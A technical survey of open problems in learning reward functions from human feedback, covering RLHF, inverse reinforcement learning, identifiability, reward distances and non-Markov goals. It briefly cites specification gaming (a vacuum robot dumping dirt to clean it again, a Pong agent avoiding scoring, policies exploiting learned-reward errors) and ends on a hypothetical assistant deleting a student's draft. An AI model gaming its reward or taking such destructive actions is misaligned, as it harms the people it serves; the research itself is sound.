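# Open problems in learning reward functions from feedback under realistic assumptions

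## How reward learning works when its assumptions hold

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use evidence, such as a person's behaviour or their judgements of an AI system's behaviour, to infer what that person wants the system to do. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns each situation a number that is higher when things are going better from the person's point of view. A second algorithm then trains the system to collect as much reward as it can. Developers of language models use this approach to turn a system that only continues text into an assistant that people find helpful.

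Most of the theory starts from an ideal case in which the feedback is enough to determine the reward function, the learner has a correct model of the person giving the feedback, and the environment is simple, known and fully observable. A mathematical guarantee holds under these conditions. The field's open problems come from removing them one at a time.

### Rewards, returns and policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. For a robot that clears a table, a state records where the robot and each cup are, and the actions are moves such as rolling forward, gripping and letting go. A transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that once the cup is in the gripper, how it got there doesn't affect what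 happens next. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to each action or transition as well.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the robot under a policy leaves a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it went through. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

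G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the successive states, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Because chance affects what happens, the same policy can produce different trajectories. The usual measure of a policy is therefore its expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

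All this assumes that the reward is given, and sometimes it is. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of ways to infer preferences from behaviour. A reward is harder to specify for household tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task tends to produce behaviour that scores well but leaves the person dissatisfied. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns a reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

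A system could learn to copy people instead of learning a reward. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Joar Skalse argues that copying ties a system to what people already know how to do. A chess program that learns only from human games may become slightly better than the people who played them by combining the best play of many of them, but it would need reward maximisation, or something close to it, to invent new strategies.

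Developers increasingly do without a learned reward when a program can check the outcome. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rewards from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests, now dominate the training of reasoning models and agents, while developers use rewards learned from human preferences to make language models helpful and harmless. The practitioners' advice in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is to make a task checkable if at all possible, because a learned reward is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be made checkable, so developers still use learned rewards for it.

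### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from the behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the first methods, which assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Later versions allow for mistakes. In maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, the learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour. For a driver, these might be minutes spent, tolls paid and left turns. The learner guesses the weights, works out the policy that a sensible but noisy demonstrator would follow under that guess, and calculates how much of each feature the policy would accumulate. If the real driver made fewer left turns than the policy predicts,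 the learner lowers the weight on left turns. It repeats these steps until the policy's feature totals match the demonstrator's. Each repetition requires solving the whole MDP, so in this classic form the learner must know the transition probabilities beforehand.

The method has worked at scale. Rawat and Rust report that an early version correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample of taxi trips in Pittsburgh. In 2024 Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. The method can work this well without finding the true reward, the one that expresses what the person wants. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly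 as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

Demonstrations still have drawbacks. Someone has to be able to perform the task well, it is hard for a learner to outperform its demonstrator, and people often do not behave as they would like a machine to behave (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

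In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people only have to recognise good behaviour. Researchers had worked with pairwise preferences since about 2011, and Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Their system ran three processes in parallel. An agent acted in its environment and adjusted its policy to maximise predicted reward. An evaluator compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's runs, and either picked the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare. A neural network, the reward model, was trained to fit all the judgements so far, and the agent used its updated predictions as the reward.

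Christiano and colleagues found that, on a set of simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function was available. But when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the researchers concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns.

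Reward learning for language models has the same parts: the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train the model to imitate good human-written responses. They then have people compare pairs of responses and fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, they train the policy on the learned reward, with a penalty for straying far from the model trained by imitation. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate decision, so the trajectory has only one step.

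*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options, made by a person who tends to choose options with more reward. In a comparison, the set is the two clips the person is shown. In a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have produced, so the one they did produce is evidence against all the others. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. That choice ranks what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, above what it was about to do, so the robot should conclude that its plan had a low reward. When the set of options isn't given, the learner has to guess it, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

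### What unlimited comparisons would settle

To use a choice as evidence, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the true reward. The usual one for comparisons is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (G(A) − G(B)))

P is the probability that the evaluator picks trajectory A over trajectory B, and G(A) and G(B) are the returns of the two under the true reward. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The positive number β sets how closely choices follow returns. When β is near zero, the evaluator chooses almost at random, and when it is very large, the evaluator picks the better trajectory almost every time. Researchers call such an evaluator Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the odds of choosing the better option grow exponentially with the difference in value. Statisticians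 call the formula for pairs the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other.

Suppose that three trajectories A, B and C have returns of 3, 2 and 0, and that β = 1.

| Comparison | Difference in return | How often the evaluator picks the first | Log-odds of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
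| A against B | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 0.95 | 3 |

A learner sees only the third column of the table. Taking the log-odds of a rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes the sigmoid. For example, a rate of 0.73 gives 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, whose natural logarithm is about 1 (the table's last column uses the unrounded rates). This recovers the differences in return exactly, but not the returns themselves, because returns of 13, 12 and 10 would have produced the same choices as 3, 2 and 0.

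A single choice moderately shifts the probabilities a learner assigns to reward functions. Suppose the learner starts with equal probability on two reward functions, one under which A beats B by 1 and another under which B beats A by 1. After the evaluator picks A, the learner should assign probability 0.73 to the first. A second, independent pick of A raises that to 0.88.

The guarantee extends the three-trajectory example to a whole environment. Unlimited Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fully observed trajectories determine the return of every possible trajectory up to a single added constant, and therefore determine the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proved the guarantee, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the simpler form stated here.

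1. With unlimited data, every pair of possible trajectories comes up again and again, so the rate at which the evaluator picks one over the other settles at its exact probability.
2. The sigmoid never gives the same probability for two different inputs. Each probability therefore corresponds to exactly one difference in return, which the learner finds by taking the log-odds and dividing by β.
3. Choose any trajectory as a reference. Every other return equals the reference's return plus a known difference, so a single number remains unknown. Adding that number to every trajectory raises the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and the policy that comes out best is still the best.

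If the learner doesn't know β, it recovers the differences only up to a common positive factor, which also doesn't change the ranking of policies.

The guarantee depends on the evaluator making mistakes. If the evaluator always picked the better trajectory, we could learn only the order A, B, C, which is the same whether the returns are 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 1 and 0. The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. If one policy always produces B and another produces A or C with equal probability, the second has an expected return of 1.5. The first policy is therefore better if B is worth 2, but worse if B is worth 1. Under the assumed noise, the frequency of errors indicates how much better one trajectory is than another, but other kinds of error may not provide this information. Skalse and colleagues accordingly stress that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

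The result depends just as heavily on unlimited data. An environment with ten states allows up to 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty states. Large reward differences are also hard to measure directly, because evaluators rarely pick the worse trajectory. At β = 1, an evaluator facing a difference of 10 does so about once in 22,000 comparisons. In practice, a learner sees a tiny fraction of the possible pairs and relies on a neural network to generalize to the rest. The guarantee is best read as an upper limit on what a learner could infer from comparisons, and it doesn't estimate how much can be learned from a few hundred of them.

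### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The first group of assumptions is that the reward is identifiable and expressible. It has to be identifiable at least as far as its intended use requires. The guarantee fixes returns, which is enough to determine the optimal policy in the environment where the comparisons took place, but reward functions that share those returns can give different returns in other environments. The reward is expressible if what the person wants fits into one number per step, added up over time. If someone wants a robot never to ask the same question twice, a reward that depends only on the current state cannot express this unless the state includes a record of past questions. Skalse calls discounted single-number rewards of this kind the current default but doubts that they are self-evidently right. Alternatives include several rewards kept separate, rewards that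 depend on history, and formal logics for statements about time.

The standard analysis assumes a single evaluator with one fixed reward function, whose mood and circumstances make no difference. This evaluator sees everything relevant to the return and chooses exactly as the behavioural model predicts. Lang and colleagues grant that real people are not Boltzmann-rational, but defend the assumption as optimistic because they expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those that arise under it. Christiano and colleagues found the basic formula inadequate in early experiments and changed it to allow a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people still make slips even when one clip is far better. For A against C in the example, such slips lower the observed rate from 0.95 to 0.91, and a learner that does not model them would infer a difference of about 2.3 when the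 true difference is 3.

The last assumptions concern the environment, which should be finite, known and Markov, and should let the agent recover from mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorems for finite MDPs in which the state is fully observed. Realistic state spaces are enormous. A grid with ten points along each of twenty dimensions, for example, has 10²⁰ states. Knowing the transitions matters most in IRL, because an action is evidence of a preference only if we know what it and its alternatives would have led to. Recovery from mistakes matters because of how agents learn. Rawat and Rust explain that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, reaches the right values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent therefore has to try bad actions repeatedly, which is impossible if one of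 them wrecks the robot.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave an early list of 23 problems that arise outside this setting. They group the problems by source: the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or training the reward model and policy together. They class 13 as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could deal with them, and ten as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be RLHF. For example, they class evaluators' mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, and the difficulty of representing one person's values, or a diverse society, with a single reward function as fundamental. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, and they support their classifications with brief reasons rather than proofs. They also revise the usual model of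 feedback, replacing its single evaluator with a varied population of people who judge in particular contexts and may see only part of the behaviour.

A catalogue like this can show that an assumption is false without showing how much damage that does. Skalse's agenda is to prove theorems about the damage. It starts with the language for stating goals, then turns to how close two reward functions must be for an agent to safely maximise one in place of the other. Numerical difference is a poor measure of this closeness. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its values greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same. If a reward function is almost zero everywhere, flipping its sign hardly changes its values but reverses the ranking. The agenda also covers what happens when the learned reward is not close enough, which algorithms end up close given enough data, and how an agent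 should optimise a reward that it knows to be somewhat wrong.

For Skalse, the crucial question is how sensitive the algorithms are to errors in their assumptions. Nobody observes a reward function directly, so every method has to make assumptions about ethics and human psychology, and we shouldn't expect these to be exactly right. Skalse would trust a method only if it still works when its assumptions contain small and moderate errors.

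## Reward functions that no amount of data can tell apart

Even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person, many reward functions may fit the data equally well, so the data may not identify the right one. Researchers call this partial identifiability. An extreme example is a constant reward function, which gives every action the same reward. It makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever an optimal demonstrator does.

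Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues, who proved the guarantee for comparisons, also developed a general way to check. Take a kind of data, such as demonstrations by an optimal demonstrator, and put two reward functions in the same group if they would produce identical data. A learner that fits the data perfectly will settle on some member of the true reward's group, but the data cannot determine which one. Then consider the intended use. If every reward function in a group leads to the same result, for instance the same optimal policy, the ambiguity is harmless. In symbols, f(R) is the data that a reward R produces and g(R) is the result we want to compute from it. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

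f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The groups of indistinguishable reward functions can also be used to compare kinds of data, since data that leaves smaller groups is more informative. Later analysis cannot recover information that the data has lost. For example, if a person's behaviour depends on the reward only through the average value of each action, then two reward functions with the same averages produce the same behaviour, and no analysis of that behaviour can tell them apart.

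### Potential shaping and S′-redistribution

Most of the ambiguity comes from two kinds of change to a reward function. Both are easiest to describe when the reward can depend on a transition, which consists of the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, starts by assigning a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. States where a run ends have potential 0. The new reward is

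R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, the reward increases by the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose a run has two steps with rewards 0 and 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the middle state has a potential of 5 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second becomes 10 − 5 = 5. The return is then 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is still 9, because the 5 subtracted at the second step is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the 4.5 added at the first.

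In a longer run, the potential of every intermediate state cancels in the same way, leaving only the potential of the starting state s₀. The return of every run from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

S′-redistribution, where S′ is the random next state, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose a robot's attempts to grip a cup succeed half the time. One reward function gives 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, and another gives 0 for a success and 10 for a failure. The average reward for an attempt is 5 under both, so both lead to the same behaviour, even though the second rewards failure. Transitions that never happen can have any reward, because they don't contribute to the average.

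Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

### What behaviour and comparisons leave undetermined

When the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, a learner can use the log-odds of the demonstrator's choices, as it would with comparisons, to recover the differences in long-run value between the actions available in a state. But the demonstrator never chooses between actions in different states, so the behaviour doesn't determine how valuable the states themselves are.

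Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count exactly what is missing. They assume a closely related demonstrator, who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and a reward that depends only on the state and the action. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in total. The other 100 are the long-run values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of these values, v(s), exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

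R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, and E is the average over possible next states. The two terms in v are potential shaping again, with −v as the potential.

An optimal demonstrator, like an evaluator who never errs, doesn't reveal how much worse the other options are. Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal will fit the data. The learner can still recover an optimal policy, but it cannot rank the rest. This is a serious problem in complex environments, where training rarely finds the best policy and the learned reward is needed to compare imperfect ones. Even recovering an optimal policy requires a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Otherwise, the learner can't tell whether an unused action is equally good or worse, and it may learn a reward that treats a bad action as a good one.

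Comparisons leave less of the reward function undetermined because the evaluator sees how each action turned out. A single comparison of a successful grip with a failed one is enough to tell apart the two reward functions for the gripper. Comparisons of complete runs still cannot detect potential shaping if all starting states have the same potential. Otherwise, shaping would change the total reward of runs from different starting states by different amounts. Comparing fragments of runs removes this remaining ambiguity. In the two-step example, comparing the first step with an empty clip, which is worth 0, shows whether that step is worth 0 or 4.5.

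| Unlimited data from | What stays undetermined | Sufficient in the same environment for |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policy |
| A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards of transitions that no run can reach | The ranking of all policies |
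| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions | The ranking of all policies |

The last row optimistically assumes that evaluators compare fragments of every length, including empty ones. Real evaluators usually see clips of similar length. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

### Reusing a reward in another environment

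The table's results are mostly reassuring if the agent stays in the environment where the learner collected its data. But one reason to learn a reward function, instead of copying behaviour, is to use it in a new environment.

Suppose the robot can also push the cup aside for a guaranteed reward of 4. With the old gripper, an attempt to grip is worth 5 under both reward functions, so a good demonstrator usually grips, and this behaviour fits both. If the owner then installs a gripper that succeeds 90% of the time, an attempt is worth 9 under the function that rewards success but only 1 under the function that rewards failure. A robot trained on the second function will then push the cup aside, and so do worse with the better gripper than it did with the old one.

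Skalse and Abate give an example in which the two rewards become exact opposites. An agent moves around a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One reward could give 1 for any rightward move, straight or diagonal, while the other gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal. Both then average 1 for an attempt to go right. If both rewards have their signs reversed for leftward moves and are 0 for moving straight up or down, their averages are equal for every action. If the grid is no longer slippery, the agent should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

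Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, its expected reward in the new one can take any value while the reward function still fits all the old behaviour perfectly. Skalse and Abate add that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, two reward functions that both fit the old behaviour can come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders in the new environment.

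A tiny change in the environment can do so much damage because the hidden part of the reward can be as large as we like. If the reward is x for a successful grip and 10 − x for a failed one, the average at a 50% success rate is 5 for every x. At 51%, the average is 4.9 + 0.02x. With x = −1,000, the average reward per attempt therefore drops from 5 to about −15.

Changing the discount factor causes the same problem for reward functions that differ by potential shaping. Suppose the two-step example also has a direct route to the end with a reward of 6. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two-step route is worth 9 under both the original and the shaped rewards, which beats the direct route. At 0.5, the two-step route is worth 5 under the original rewards, so the direct route is better, but it is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 under the shaped rewards, so it is still the better route there.

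These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that better guarantees may hold if the true reward function is probably simple and the learner looks for simple ones. Such a learner is unlikely to choose a function that gives −1,000 for a success and 1,010 for a failure. But a preference for simplicity doesn't help with the original gripper example, where rewarding failure is just as simple as rewarding success. Only knowledge about people, or a different kind of data, would rule out the function that rewards failure.

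The theorem also assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. If it depends only on the current state and the action, S′-redistribution is no longer possible. Transfer can still fail, because the v(s′) term in Cao and colleagues' formula is averaged using the old environment's transition probabilities and no longer cancels when those probabilities change.

Unlimited comparisons of complete runs determine the reward function except for potential shaping and the rewards of transitions that no run could reach. Potential shaping is harmless under any transition rule as long as the discount factor stays the same. A reward learned from these comparisons should therefore carry over to a new environment with different transition probabilities, provided that every transition possible there was also possible in the original environment. This is an advantage over demonstrations for transfer,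 although it assumes that the evaluator sees everything relevant.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In practice a learned reward is never exactly equivalent to the true one, so researchers need to measure how much the two differ. Comparing their values directly doesn't work. Testing the learned reward on held-out data only shows that it is accurate on similar data, and an agent that optimises it will reach situations the data didn't cover. Researchers can also train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true one, but this takes a lot of compute, and a bad score could come from either the reward or the training.

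Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions that remove the differences that don't matter before comparing the functions. The calculation has three steps.

1. Replace each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all rewards related by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to pick a reference policy, such as choosing actions at random, and replace the reward of each action with the action's advantage: how much more return the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows the reference policy, compared with following the reference policy throughout.
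2. Divide each standard version by its overall size, so that multiplying all rewards by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the results. Halving it gives a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1, for opposite ones.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions and then stops. The advantage of an action is its reward minus the average reward of the three.

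| | Rewards for the three actions | After steps 1 and 2 | Direct distance from the true reward | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 3, 6 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward A | 10, 20, 30 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 31.1 | 0 |
| Learned reward B | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 6.7 | 1 |

Reward B is much closer to the true reward than reward A is when the distance is measured directly, even though A ranks the actions perfectly and B ranks them backwards.

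The case for STARC rests on a bound on how much harm a learned reward can do. Suppose we replace policy π₁ with policy π₂ because the learned reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Let J₁ be expected return under the true reward R₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the true return we lose by switching. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, d is the STARC distance, and U is a constant for the environment. A small distance limits the loss from any such switch, including a switch to the policy that the learned reward rates best. The loss also has a matching lower bound. For some pair of policies, it is at least another positive constant times the bracket times d, so a large distance always means a real risk of losing return. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

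Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions, a standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimates put four altered rewards in the expected order, but the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9, and the correct distance is 0. For comparison, the estimate for the reversed reward was 1.7, on a scale without the halving. Sampling noise inflates the estimated distances, so for now they are better for ranking learned rewards than for certifying that one is safe.

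STARC has two further limits. Calculating the distance requires the true reward, so it is useful for theory and for experiments in which researchers already know that reward. The distance is also specific to one transition rule and one discount factor. The two gripper rewards have a distance of 0 with the old gripper, but they may have a different distance with the new one.

### Shrinking the set of candidates, or choosing safely from it

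If behavior in one environment doesn't determine the reward, one remedy is to observe people in several. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two causes of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises because some reward functions express the same preferences in different ways, a difference Amin and Singh consider superficial. Experimental ambiguity arises because the demonstrator never faced a choice that would distinguish the candidate reward functions. Observing behavior in more environments can remove experimental ambiguity. If the learner can design the environments, the number required grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

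Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward in their setting. With 100 states and four actions, the learner has 200 unknown state values, 100 for each environment. The same reward function must fit the behaviour in both, which gives 400 equations, one for each state and action. If the actions' effects differ enough between the environments, these equations determine the reward up to a single added constant. Observing behaviour under two different discount factors can also identify the reward. In the two-step example, the shaped rewards fit perfectly at a discount factor of 0.9, but they don't fit a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 who usually takes the direct route.

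The requirement that the environments "differ enough" is demanding in practice. When two environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the reward. The reward must also be the same in both environments, and nobody can set a person's discount factor. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Cevher and colleagues, 2022) makes the condition easier to check by restating it in terms of the rank of a matrix, and proves that it is necessary as well as sufficient. For most purposes, the paper's more useful result is a set of conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

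Sometimes no more data are available. Most algorithms then pick one of the fitting rewards more or less arbitrarily and proceed as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of rewards that fit and making the decision whose worst-case loss across that set is smallest:

choose x to minimise max L(r, x), where r ranges over all rewards that fit.

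L(r, x) is the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. The lowest worst-case loss that any decision can achieve, over the rewards consistent with the data, measures how uninformative the data are for the task. This measure is finer than the test by groups, which classifies a kind of data as insufficient even when the remaining rewards differ only trivially.

The Rob-ReL algorithm handles one family of problems, in which the learner estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. In the paper's example, a simulated person called Alice values balls, squares and triangles along a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much more Alice values steering right than left, and the true answer is 0.39. It receives six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The reward functions consistent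 with this feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

The example also shows that a robust choice may offer little protection. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers, and the error bound on the best available guess is four times the size of the guess. The learner can at least detect that it needs more feedback, which an arbitrary choice would have hidden. The bound holds only if the true reward is in the set, and a wrong model of how Alice gives feedback could exclude the true reward.

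A third direction is to ask for rewards that are equivalent everywhere, but it is unsettled which reward functions rank policies identically under every transition rule. Potential shaping and positive scaling always preserve the ranking, while S′-redistribution may not, because it depends on the transition rule. Skalse and Abate show by example that shaping and scaling are not the only changes that always preserve it. Suppose that only one action in one state ever earns a reward, which is 1 if the action leads to state A and 0.5 if it leads to state B. Swapping the two rewards doesn't change how policies rank under any transition rule. Both versions rank policies by how much, and how early, they use that action, or all policies tie because the action never earns a reward under either version. But no combination of shaping and scaling turns one version into the other.

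Finding the exact condition is an open problem in Skalse's agenda, and so is determining when two rewards have the same optimal policies under every transition rule. An answer would be the starting point for a STARC-like distance that covers all environments at once. Skalse and Abate see little immediate use for such a distance in IRL, because demonstrations in a single environment could never ensure that it is small. It could be more useful for learning from comparisons, which leave less of the reward undetermined.

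### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that many reasonable goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward, meaning a single number per step that depends only on the current state and action. The discussion so far has assumed that the true reward exists and that the difficulty is finding it. For these goals, that assumption fails if the reward must be Markov.

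They define a goal as a ranking of all policies because the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly, as well as put the best one first. Under a weaker definition, where a goal is just one policy that should come out best, some Markov reward would express the goal whenever that policy takes a fixed action in each state.

Consider a robot that has time to help one of two housemates, Ann or Ben. Its owner wants it to be fair and judges each policy by the expected benefit to whichever housemate does worse.

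| Policy | Ann's expected benefit | Ben's expected benefit | The lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always help Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The owner prefers the coin flip to both alternatives. A single reward function would assign a number x to helping Ann and a number y to helping Ben. The coin flip would then earn (x + y)/2 on average, which can't be greater than both x and y, so no choice of x and y produces the owner's ranking.

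Skalse and Abate prove that this failure is typical of goals that combine several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a goal's ranking of policies only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, where one reward matters only to break ties in another, and constraints, where the agent maximises one reward once another has reached a threshold. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in social choice, under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

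Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total return. √5 is about 2.2, while half of √11 is about 1.7, so the certain return scores higher. A Markov reward has to add up step by step, however, and the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if a Markov reward ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order as the original, its returns must be a positive multiple of the original returns plus a constant. This rules out the square root and any other curved function. The theorem requires the rankings to match even on trajectories that are impossible in a particular environment.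 In an environment where each state can be reached in only one way, a designer could build the square root into the reward, but would need detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward would stop working elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate's last class of goals concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to avoid places it couldn't return from, but not to actually return. A designer who knows the environment can penalise those places, but they differ between environments, so no fixed reward expresses the instruction in all of them. Such goals are useful when a simulation is imperfect, because avoiding states close to danger leaves a margin for error. They also place much of the research on avoiding side effects in this class.

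Reinforcement learning can address all of these goals. Researchers already have algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and certain kinds of risk aversion. For goals that are smooth functions of several expected returns, Skalse and Abate suggest a general method that calculates how the overall score changes with the policy and adjusts the policy to improve it. For goals about what is possible, they propose rewards that take the transition rule as an input. Icarte and colleagues developed reward machines, which use a small automaton to track relevant events so that the reward can depend on history.

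Learning such goals from people is the harder problem. Most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward, and if a reward of that kind can't express the person's goal, even one that fits the data perfectly will rank some policies wrongly. Work on learning other kinds of goals is still limited, and Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose by pursuing the closest Markov reward instead.

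## Inferring rewards with a wrong model of human behaviour

A learner can infer the wrong reward because it is wrong about how people behave, even when a Markov reward can express what a person wants and the data are enough to identify it. A behavioural model is misspecified when it doesn't match how the person chooses. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. A Boltzmann-rational model allows only for random mistakes, so a learner using it cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that models people as impatient might infer that the student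 enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

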